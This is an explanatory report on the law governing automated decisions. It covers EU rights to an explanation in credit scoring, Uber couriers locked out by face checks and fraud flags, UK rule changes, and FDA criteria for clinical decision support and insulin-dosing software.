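Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do before any decision is made, from explaining why the system made a particular decision. They read Article 15 as promising only the general explanation, partly because "envisaged consequences" lie in the future. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right to an explanation in the binding text, but that it ended up in a recital.

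Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that the two accounts are hard to separate, because anyone who fully knows how a system works and what data went in can derive the particular decision. This is true of the simple dosing rule, but a patient could rerun a neural network, get the same dose and still not understand it. Selbst and Powles also argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, and the Court later reasoned similarly.

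### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

A company could still avoid both articles if someone else formally made the decision. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not find out how the agency produced the score, since the lender does not know and the agency would not have to explain. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

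The same reasoning might apply to a firm that sells face checks to a delivery company, if the delivery company locks out everyone who fails. A court would have to extend the ruling from credit scores to face checks. If the firm only processes photos on the delivery company's instructions, the delivery company must give the explanation itself.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed a very good credit standing. The company's only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

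CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain. The company appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information, although the company had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should disclose at least:

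- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as age bands

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the company's answer was true. In 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

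### What the Court required

The Court began with the word "meaningful". Its equivalents in other languages mean useful (Dutch), relevant (Romanian) or important (Polish), and the Court decided that the information must be all of these as well as intelligible.

The main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to state their view and contest the decision (paragraph 55). They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision (56). The Court drew on recital 71 to conclude that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced (57). This settled the main point of the academic dispute and went against the position of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

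The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form (58). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement, because most people could not follow either (59). The person must be able to tell which of their data the software used, and the company cannot refuse to explain because the operations are complex (61).

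For profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result (62). For instance, the company might tell her that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her current address for two years instead of six months.

The ruling entitles CK to more than the company gave her, but it does not adopt the expert's list. A company may supply its formula along with a plain explanation, since the Court objected only to providing the formula alone. But without the formula or the comparison scores, CK has to take the company's account largely on trust. The Court treated the accuracy of her personal data as a separate matter, covered by the general right to see that data (63).

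It did address the contradiction in what she had been told. The company must explain how the real assessment came about if it differed from the one described to her (65).

The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Its interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same issue (Court of Justice of the EU, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025).

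### Who decides what stays secret

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A credit-scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a trade secret.

The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see (74–76). Its decision should not leave the person with no information.

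The courier has little need for the face-matching network's weights, so an authority could reasonably let the company keep them secret. He has a much better claim to his score and the threshold. Revealing the threshold of 0.80 would be of little help to an impostor who can't run the software to score their own photos, though the company might argue otherwise.

This arrangement protects trade secrets without letting companies judge their own claims to secrecy. It is also slow if a company resists, which makes the right of little use to a courier who needs to work this week. CK won her case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the result when the Court ruled in February 2025.

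### Two answers to a courier

Suppose the courier who scored 0.79 asks the delivery company why it locked him out, and it replies:

> Your identity check failed. Our neural network converts each photo into a vector of 512 numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The check fails if the cosine is below 0.80. All further details are trade secrets.

This answer would probably fail the Court's test, even though everything in it may be true. The courier gets a formula but does not learn which photos the software compared, so he has nothing to contest. The company has also decided for itself what is secret. A vaguer reply, such as "we could not verify you for security reasons", would fail more clearly.

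A better answer might be:

> On 3 March at 8:02, our software compared your selfie with the profile photo you uploaded in 2021. It used no other information about you. It gave the two photos a similarity score of 0.79, and any score below 0.80 locks the account. No employee looked at the photos before the lockout. We have now repeated the check with the same selfie and your 2025 licence photo. The score was 0.88, so you could have worked if we had used that photo. We attach all three photos. You can contest the lockout, send us your comments and ask for an employee to compare the photos.

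The courier now knows which data the software used, how they led to the result and what would have changed it. He can argue that the company should not have relied on a photo from 2021, and he can ask for his lost earnings.

Even this answer may not satisfy the duty to explain. The Court left the national judge to decide whether a counterfactual is enough, and its remark about counterfactuals concerned profiling, which means evaluating things like a person's finances, health or behaviour. A face check that only confirms identity may not be profiling. The duty covers automated decisions with or without profiling, but another judge could ask for more than a counterfactual.

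### Whether a low-fidelity explanation is enough

The words "actually applied" make it harder for companies to rely on post-hoc explanations. Suppose a heat map highlights the courier's new beard, and the company tells him the beard lowered his score. If a clean-shaven selfie taken the same week in the same light also scores 0.79, the beard was probably not the reason. If so, the company has described a principle its software did not apply, and the explanation should fail however clearly it is written.

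The Court's treatment of CK's case supports this reading, although the Court did not mention fidelity. The company had given her an account that didn't match the real assessment, and the Court required it to explain the real one.

An explanation can also predict the right result while misstating how the system reached it. For example, the formula that used blood-pressure tablets instead of age would mislead patients about which of their data the dosing network used, contrary to paragraph 61.

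The harder case is an explanation that names the right data but describes their influence only roughly. The Court cannot have wanted perfect fidelity, because it rejected complete descriptions as too long. A sensible rule would let companies leave out details but not make false statements about the individual decision. Fidelity that is good on average would then not be enough, because the company would have to check that the explanation is accurate for the person asking.

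A company cannot explain the principles by which a network compares two faces if nobody can state them, and the Court does not accept complexity as an excuse. On a stricter reading of the ruling, companies would therefore have to use interpretable models for these decisions or leave them to people. Paragraph 62 makes this reading less likely, since a company can give a true counterfactual about a network that nobody understands. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had recommended counterfactuals for this reason.

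The company obtained the counterfactual in the second letter by rerunning the real software, so it accurately describes what the software would have done, but it may still omit something important. A newer photo might have let the courier in even if the software also gives lower scores to people with dark skin, and a courier who hears only about the photo has no reason to suspect this. He couldn't find out from his own case, but the data protection authority could investigate, because Article 58 lets it demand the information it needs from the company, including results for many couriers.

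### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package's amendments to the AI Act are already in force, but the GDPR part is still under negotiation.

The current article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission would instead allow such decisions when any one of those three conditions applies. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The law firm Steptoe expects this to significantly change the EU's approach to automated decisions.

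The main argument for the change concerns the word "necessary". A person could make almost any decision that software makes, though more slowly. If that possibility ruled out automation, the contract exception would cover almost nothing, and a delivery company with 10,000 couriers would have to either employ staff to compare selfies every morning or rely on consent. Consent is not obviously the better safeguard, because couriers may not feel free to refuse it.

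In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, calls the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change in wording could matter in doubtful cases because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, even though "forbidden except in three cases" and "allowed only in three cases" literally permit the same decisions.

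Some critics think the package does too little for companies. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that unless regulators are reformed, they will interpret the new exemptions as narrowly as they interpreted the old rules.

Several member states have resisted the new structure and asked to keep the prohibition with its limited exceptions, according to an April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But member states accepted the Commission's point about contracts. Under a recital in the June draft of their position, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a company may automate a decision that a human could also make, though it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

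The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany raised objections about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can then begin. In June, a draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

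Two other parts of the package could affect the courier more than the rewording of Article 22. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the member states want to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. The change is meant to stop abuse, but the courier gets his explanation through an access request, and a company could label a persistent complainant abusive. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

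The package would also make one-to-one face checks easier to justify. Under the Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies could process biometric data, with safeguards, when they need it to verify a claimed identity, but should, where possible, prefer methods that do not use such data. Unless legislators also amend Article 22(4), a company that automatically locks couriers out after a face check would still need the couriers' explicit consent or a law in the public interest.

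## Uber drivers and couriers locked out by automated checks

At 9:13 p.m. on 30 April 2021, Uber Eats emailed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in Oxfordshire, to say it had permanently suspended his account because he had shared it "on multiple occasions". He could not work without the account. Before midnight he received a second message saying he had failed a face check.

Manjang, who is Black and of African descent, had delivered for Uber Eats since November 2019. In 2020 the company began asking couriers for selfies, which Microsoft software could compare with their profile photos. He replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist and that the app made him take selfies several times a day. Uber restated its decision and, the next morning, cited "continued mismatches". The first judgment in his case, Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and Others* (2022), records that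 he then asked for a person to review the photos. Uber answered that it had reviewed the account and gave a third reason for closing it, which the second judgment, Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and Others* (2023), records as repeated flags for improper use of the app.

In October 2021 he brought claims for harassment, victimisation (punishing someone for complaining about discrimination) and indirect race discrimination. The App Drivers and Couriers Union and Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), paid for the case, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*.

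Indirect discrimination is a practice that applies to everyone but disadvantages one group without good justification. Under UK case law, Manjang had to prove that the checks disadvantaged Black couriers and that this had affected him, but he did not have to prove why the checks had that effect. He therefore needed error rates and his own records more than an explanation of how the software worked.

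### Uber's version

Uber replied that its software had never rejected him. Couriers could choose whether software or people compared their photos. If the software rejected a selfie, three reviewers looked at it. If the courier had chosen human review, Uber recorded a failure when at least two of the three reviewers saw no match.

Manjang went through 43 identity checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He passed all 36 that he chose to have done by software, and failed one of the seven for which he chose human reviewers, on 1 December 2020. Because couriers may send someone else to work in their place, Uber then asked him to register a substitute, but he did not.

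On 28 and 29 April 2021, Uber's systems flagged four attempts to log in to his account because the places and times suggested more than one user. Under a rule it called McFly, Uber closed any account with four such flags and one past failed check. It disclosed this rule only after the first hearing, according to the Employment Tribunals' second judgment.

Uber later recovered the December selfie and concluded that, although it was dark, it probably did show Manjang. So by Uber's own account, people made the mistake, which helped trigger an automatic rule five months later. Without that failed check, the four flags would not have triggered the rule.

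Manjang's 36 passes weaken the claim that the software could not recognise him, but don't refute it. If it had wrongly rejected him 5% of the time, he would still have had a 16% chance of passing 36 checks in a row. The record may also have been incomplete. Uber's witness said that when a selfie was not clear enough, no check took place and the system logged no failure. A courier with dark skin who works at night might therefore have to retake more selfies, with no recorded failures. That would fit Manjang's complaint, but nobody tested it.

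His lawyers added that human reviewers can be biased too, citing research on the difficulty people have in recognising faces of another race. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, alleged in a statement published by the union ADCU that Uber had singled Manjang out for extra checks because of his ethnicity. Uber called the allegation speculation because he had not named a white courier who faced fewer checks.

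Uber twice asked the tribunal to throw out Manjang's claims or make him pay a deposit to continue. The judge refused in July 2022 and largely confirmed the refusal in October 2023, because only a full hearing could establish what role the face checks had played. The tribunal scheduled that 17-day hearing for November 2024, but the parties settled in March. Uber paid Manjang an undisclosed sum without admitting liability, according to the EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*. Uber maintained that automated face verification was not why he lost access, theHRDIRECTOR reports. BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) points out that the settlement left the question of racial bias untested.

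Uber had restored his account in September 2021, four and a half months after closing it, without telling him.

### False matches and false non-matches

A one-to-one check can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, the software accepts an impostor whose photo scores above the threshold. In a false non-match, it rejects the right person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. For example, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 would stop a courier's cousin who scores 0.82, but also the courier himself if he scores 0.83 in bad light.

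Even a low error rate produces many refusals when checks are frequent. If the false non-match rate is p, the chance that an honest person fails at least once in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 10,000 honest couriers who each take one check a day for 250 working days.

| False non-match rate | Couriers refused per day | Refused at least once in the year | Refused at least twice |
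|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | About 2,200 | About 260 |
| 0.5% | 50 | About 7,100 | About 3,600 |
| 1% | 100 | About 9,200 | About 7,100 |

The last column matters because, in 2021, a second confirmed failure closed an Uber Eats account unless the courier appealed successfully. Human review should prevent most mistaken closures. If reviewers corrected nine out of ten of the software's mistakes, a 1% error rate would fall to 0.1%. But three reviewers looking at the same dark photo may all make the same mistake, so a majority vote protects couriers less than it seems to.

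The calculation assumes that every courier is equally likely to fail a check. In practice, failures would cluster among people with old profile photos or poor lighting, so fewer couriers would ever fail, but some would fail repeatedly.

### Error rates in different groups

NIST, the US standards institute, found in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. In its one-to-one tests, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces.

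These figures do not show how often honest Black couriers are refused, because such a refusal is a false non-match. The two errors have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which compares current algorithms in tables last updated in March 2025, false matches vary between groups even with perfect photos, for instance because a group was under-represented in the training data. False non-matches depend strongly on photo quality. They are more common when dark skin is poorly lit, fair skin is overexposed, or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall or short person.

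High false match rates can still hurt honest workers indirectly. They make it easier for an impostor from the same group to use a worker's account, and a company that raises its threshold in response will refuse more real account holders.

The best algorithms now have low false non-match rates for every group, meaning they rarely reject a genuine user. Paravision, a face recognition company, reports in *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* that its software's rate stayed below 0.65% for all groups in NIST's June 2023 test, with the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000. That could still mean up to 65 wrongful refusals in every 10,000 checks of genuine users. NIST's test compares airport immigration photos with good portraits, and the error rate could be higher for selfies taken on a dark street.

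Grother's presentation of NIST's results shows large gains by one developer between 2017 and 2026 and lists the use of old algorithms as a risk. Workers benefit from such gains only if their company updates its software. Microsoft had acknowledged that its software worked less well for people from ethnic minorities, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

### Alleged fraud and the Amsterdam rulings

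Uber has also locked out drivers for reasons unrelated to face checks. Some of them sued in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case involving drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had informed them by notice, without any personal contact.

Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that this review was little more than symbolic, because nobody had spoken to the drivers and Uber had not shown that its employees had made a real assessment. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains.

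The court ordered Uber to give the drivers meaningful information about how it had reached the decisions, so that they could understand and contest them. It rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed for that purpose, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In a companion case decided the same day, drivers sought information about how Uber assigned rides, set prices and calculated their ratings. The court also regarded several of these processes as automated decisions.

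In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not given two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK, the explanation they had won in court. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

An earlier Amsterdam judgment went further, ordering Uber in April 2021 to reinstate drivers within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). But Uber had not appeared to defend itself, so the court never tested the company's account of human review.

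The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

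Uber plans to appeal. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That number excludes drivers suspended over suspected fraud, who can lose income even if the suspension is short.

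| Case | Uber's reason | Role of face checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manjang, 2021 | Suspected account sharing | One selfie that reviewers rejected, according to Uber |
| Amsterdam appeal on deactivations, 2023 | Alleged fraud | None |
| Dutch fine, 2026 | Suspected fraud or low ratings | None reported |

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

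The old article prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects, with three exceptions. Companies may now make most such decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

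Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including the biometric data that software extracts from a face to identify someone. A company can use such data, even in part, for a solely automated decision with serious effects only if the person explicitly consents or there is a substantial public interest. If the company relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

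Uber could therefore automate a deactivation based on log-in patterns more easily than one based on a software face check. The McFly rule combined both kinds of evidence. The stricter limits would probably apply if software had rejected the December selfie, but perhaps not if people had rejected it, because a person looking at a photo does not make it biometric data.

ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". For that involvement to be meaningful, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

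Uber told the tribunal that the McFly rule was not fully automated because people had checked the December selfie, or at least because Manjang could always choose human review. That argument would be weak under the new test. The December reviewers decided whether two photos matched, not whether Manjang should lose his job the following April. The support agents replied to him after his account had closed, and they had no access to the face check records.

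The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that companies still apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. The ICO consulted on its draft guidance on automated decisions until 29 May 2026. On 13 November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow.

The right to challenge a decision works well when the company can quickly reverse it. The right is less useful to a courier who has no income while he waits, and the new rules let more companies act on a decision before reviewing it.

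### What would have helped

Manjang most needed a person who could see the evidence and reopen the account. Uber had such people in its Incident Response Team, and it told BBC News that its checks include "robust human review". But according to Uber's own evidence, the support staff who received his complaint never passed his request for a review to that team. The company put this down to human error.

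If Uber had also shown him the December selfie, he could have pointed out that it was dark and sent a better one. When Uber first reconsidered the case, its reviewers could not see the selfie because the company had restricted access to it for privacy reasons. Deleting old selfies protects workers' privacy, but if a company deletes the photo and keeps the failed result, nobody can check the accusation against the worker.

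With an accurate reason, he would have known what to dispute. The messages about a failed face check and "continued mismatches" led him to argue about his face, when Uber's concern was where and when someone had logged in. If he had known about the four flags, he could have said where he was on those two days or whether he had changed phones.

Companies object that giving detailed reasons helps impostors avoid detection. Uber introduced the log-in flags to catch drivers who lend their accounts to people it has not vetted, some of whom may not be allowed to work in the UK. Someone who knew that an account closes after four flags and a failed check could stop at three. This is a good reason to keep the exact triggers secret, but it does not justify giving a false reason or withholding the date of a failed check. Showing the account holder his own selfie would also reveal nothing about the detection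 rule.

The strength of the objection also depends on how many of the people refused are honest. Suppose impostors make 100 of 10,000 login attempts and the software stops them all. With a false non-match rate of 1%, it also refuses 99 honest couriers, so about half of those refused are honest. With a rate of 0.1%, about one in eleven is. A less accurate check makes it harder to justify treating everyone who fails it as a suspect.

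With a second way to prove their identity, many honest couriers would not have to dispute the software's result. A courier who failed a selfie check could show a passport on a video call and be back at work within the hour. These calls would require staff time, and they would not rule out account sharing, because the real account holder could answer the call and then hand the phone to someone else.

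## US rules for dosing advice and automatic insulin pumps

Manjang could ask Uber for reasons only after he had lost his account, whereas US law on medical software gives companies an incentive to provide reasons in advance. A company that lets doctors check the basis of its dosing advice may be able to sell the software without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This exemption comes from section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2016. Automatic insulin pumps do not qualify because nobody reviews each dose, so the FDA requires other evidence from their makers.

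### The four criteria

The exemption is valuable because makers of medical devices must report serious injuries to the FDA, and most need its permission before they can sell any but the lowest-risk products. Under the U.S. Code, decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from sensor systems.
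2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A single laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings that a sensor takes every few minutes count as a pattern. Software that analyses those readings is therefore a device, even if a doctor can follow every step of the analysis.

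### What a doctor must be able to review

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026 version) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers may enable independent review in other ways. The table applies the FDA's recommendations to a hypothetical program that suggests doses to hospital doctors.

| Subject | What the developer should disclose | Example |
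|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, users and patients | For doctors starting treatment in adults |
| Inputs | The data required, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they must be | Weight in kilograms, measured this week |
| Method | The general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning | A model trained on hospital records |
| Data | Enough detail to judge whether the data represent the doctor's own patients | 2,000 adults at five hospitals, few of them over 85 |
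| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including groups with untested or uneven results | Not tested in people with kidney failure |
| This patient | Relevant details, and any missing or unexpected values | No weight on record since March |

None of this requires an interpretable model. The FDA applies the same recommendations regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary. A neural network could therefore qualify if its maker describes the training data and test results well enough.

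The description may also have to cover the individual recommendation. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device partly because doctors cannot learn which "key variables" influenced its recommendations. The maker of a neural network for dosing might try to identify those variables with a feature importance ranking. But the guidance sets no standard for how faithful the ranking must be, so a doctor could receive one that misstates how the network reached the dose.

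### Urgent advice and single recommendations

Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion even if it explains its reasons clearly. The FDA argues that a doctor is unlikely to have time to review them, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The agency's examples of such software include alarms for stroke and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It also treats software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours as a device, while software that predicts future risk without such a time frame can be left unregulated.

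The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded urgent advice under the criterion on recommendations. The 2026 guidance moves the exclusion to the criterion on independent review. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that many readers mistook the move for a repeal. The National Law Review noticed that the first version of the 2026 guidance, published on 6 January, still mentioned urgency under the old heading in at least one place, which may have added to the confusion. The FDA removed that wording on 29 January.

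The FDA's policy on single recommendations changed more. In 2022, a program that named one treatment instead of offering the doctor options was a device. The FDA still considers that such a program fails the criterion on recommendations, but it now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. For example, a program may name one antibiotic for the doctor to consider, given the patient's symptoms and earlier treatment.

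This change is sensible because the old rule gave developers a reason to list an inferior second drug just to avoid regulation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers it a notable departure from the earlier guidance, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The software is still legally a device, so its maker depends on the FDA keeping its current policy.

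### Three invented dosing tools

A clinic's calculator applies the dosing rule to a patient's weight, age and other medicines, and shows the doctor the calculation. It uses only medical information, not images or sensor signals. But it outputs one exact dose, 4 mg. The FDA would overlook this if 4 mg were the only appropriate dose, but a doctor might reasonably give 3.5 or 4.5 mg, and no example in the guidance deals directly with a single dose in milligrams. A cautious developer would show a range and cite the drug's official labelling. With those changes, the calculator meets all four criteria, because the doctor also has the formula and the time to check it.

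A neural network that uses the same inputs and shows the same range fails the independent-review criterion if the doctor sees nothing else. It probably qualifies if the company adds everything in the table above and identifies the variables that most affected this patient's dose, even though nobody can follow the network's calculation.

An emergency department uses a third tool to calculate the dose of an antidote for poisoning. The tool multiplies the patient's weight by a number from a published guideline and shows the whole calculation on one line. The doctor has only minutes to act, so the tool fails the independent-review criterion and is a device. The FDA gives the same classification to a similar tool, which identifies patients at high risk of poisoning from digoxin, a heart drug, and indicates treatment with an antidote.

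| | Clinic calculator | Documented neural network | Antidote calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids images, signals and patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses medical information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives recommendations to a professional | Yes, as a range | Yes, as a range | No, it gives one urgent directive |
| Lets the professional review the basis | Yes | Probably | No |
| Result | Not a device | Probably not a device | Device |

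Of the three models, the FDA therefore regulates only the simplest. This is understandable, because a formula protects the patient only if someone has time to read it. The antidote calculator may well be safer than the network, but its safety has to come from testing before the emergency.

### Whether the exemption is too narrow or too wide

Developers complain that they cannot tell which decisions count as urgent. The FDA did not answer questions raised about this in 2022, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The term could cover many health care settings, according to the National Law Review. For example, a doctor with 20 patients may have only a minute to decide on a dose that a hospital patient needs this afternoon, even though it is not an emergency. Covington also criticises the guidance for covering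 only software for professionals and for saying too little about AI.

Some developers argue that the FDA has added restrictions that Congress did not write. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, asked the agency in 2023 to withdraw the earlier guidance for this reason. The statute gives them some support, since its four criteria for exemption do not mention urgency. A separate clause lets the FDA regulate exempt software again if it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, after publishing the evidence and taking comments for at least 30 days. Under that clause, the agency must consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the advice. Developers could argue that Congress therefore meant the FDA to consider time case by case. The FDA can reply that software does not enable professionals to review its advice if they have no time to do so.

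Others could object that the exemption is too wide. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the guidance as part of a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without prior review. Developers usually decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, so no regulator has to check whether the disclosures are true. If a patient is hurt, the maker of exempt software has no duty under the device rules to report it.

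Software can also meet the law's independent-review criterion by enabling a review, even if doctors never carry one out. The software used by the students in Lyell and colleagues' study might have met it. The students could have checked every alert, but they usually missed the dangerous prescription when the alerts were faulty.

The exemption is easiest to defend for software that applies a published guideline, because the doctor can compare the advice with the guideline and because the FDA does not approve medical textbooks either. The case is weaker for a trained network, because the doctor has no outside source to compare its advice with and must trust the company's account of its tests. A duty to report injuries would address part of this problem without requiring approval in advance.

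### How a closed loop doses insulin

The FDA considers software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient to be a medical device because its user is not a health professional and the decision is urgent. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much can cause hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can make a person lose consciousness or die.

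The standard formula for a mealtime dose is:

Dose = (carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio) + ((glucose − target) ÷ correction factor) − insulin still active

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how far one unit lowers blood glucose, measured in the US in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). For users of its pumps, Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor* recommends starting at or below 1,700 divided by the total daily units of insulin. Someone who takes 42.5 units a day would start at 40 mg/dL or lower.

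Suppose she is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Her carbohydrate ratio is 10 g per unit of insulin, her glucose is 190 mg/dL, her target is 110, and 1.5 units from an earlier dose are still working.

| Step | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the meal | 60 ÷ 10 | 6.0 |
| Correct high glucose | (190 − 110) ÷ 40 | +2.0 |
| Subtract active insulin | | −1.5 |
| Dose | | 6.5 |

She can check every step. If she types 90 g instead of 60 g, the meal line shows 9 units and the total rises to 9.5. The three extra units could lower her glucose by another 120 mg/dL, which would be dangerous.

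This formula has variants. Some calculators subtract active insulin from the whole dose, others only from the correction. With 3 units still active, the dose for the same meal would be 5 units under the first rule and 6 under the second. A user who switches pumps needs to know which rule the new one uses.

A closed-loop system gives most doses without the user's approval. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller predicts future levels, and a pump changes the flow of insulin. Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+* reports that Tandem's controller adjusts insulin every five minutes, which comes to 288 adjustments a day, many of them while the user is asleep. Most current systems are hybrids, in which users still enter their meals.

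The controller can also give extra doses automatically. When Tandem's Control-IQ+ predicts a glucose level above 180 mg/dL, it calculates the dose needed to bring the level down to 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology*. If it predicts 200 mg/dL for the woman in the example and no earlier insulin is active, the full correction is 2.25 units and the pump delivers 1.35. The dose is easy to calculate, but the prediction is harder to check because it depends on recent glucose readings and insulin doses.

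### What the FDA requires instead of an explanation

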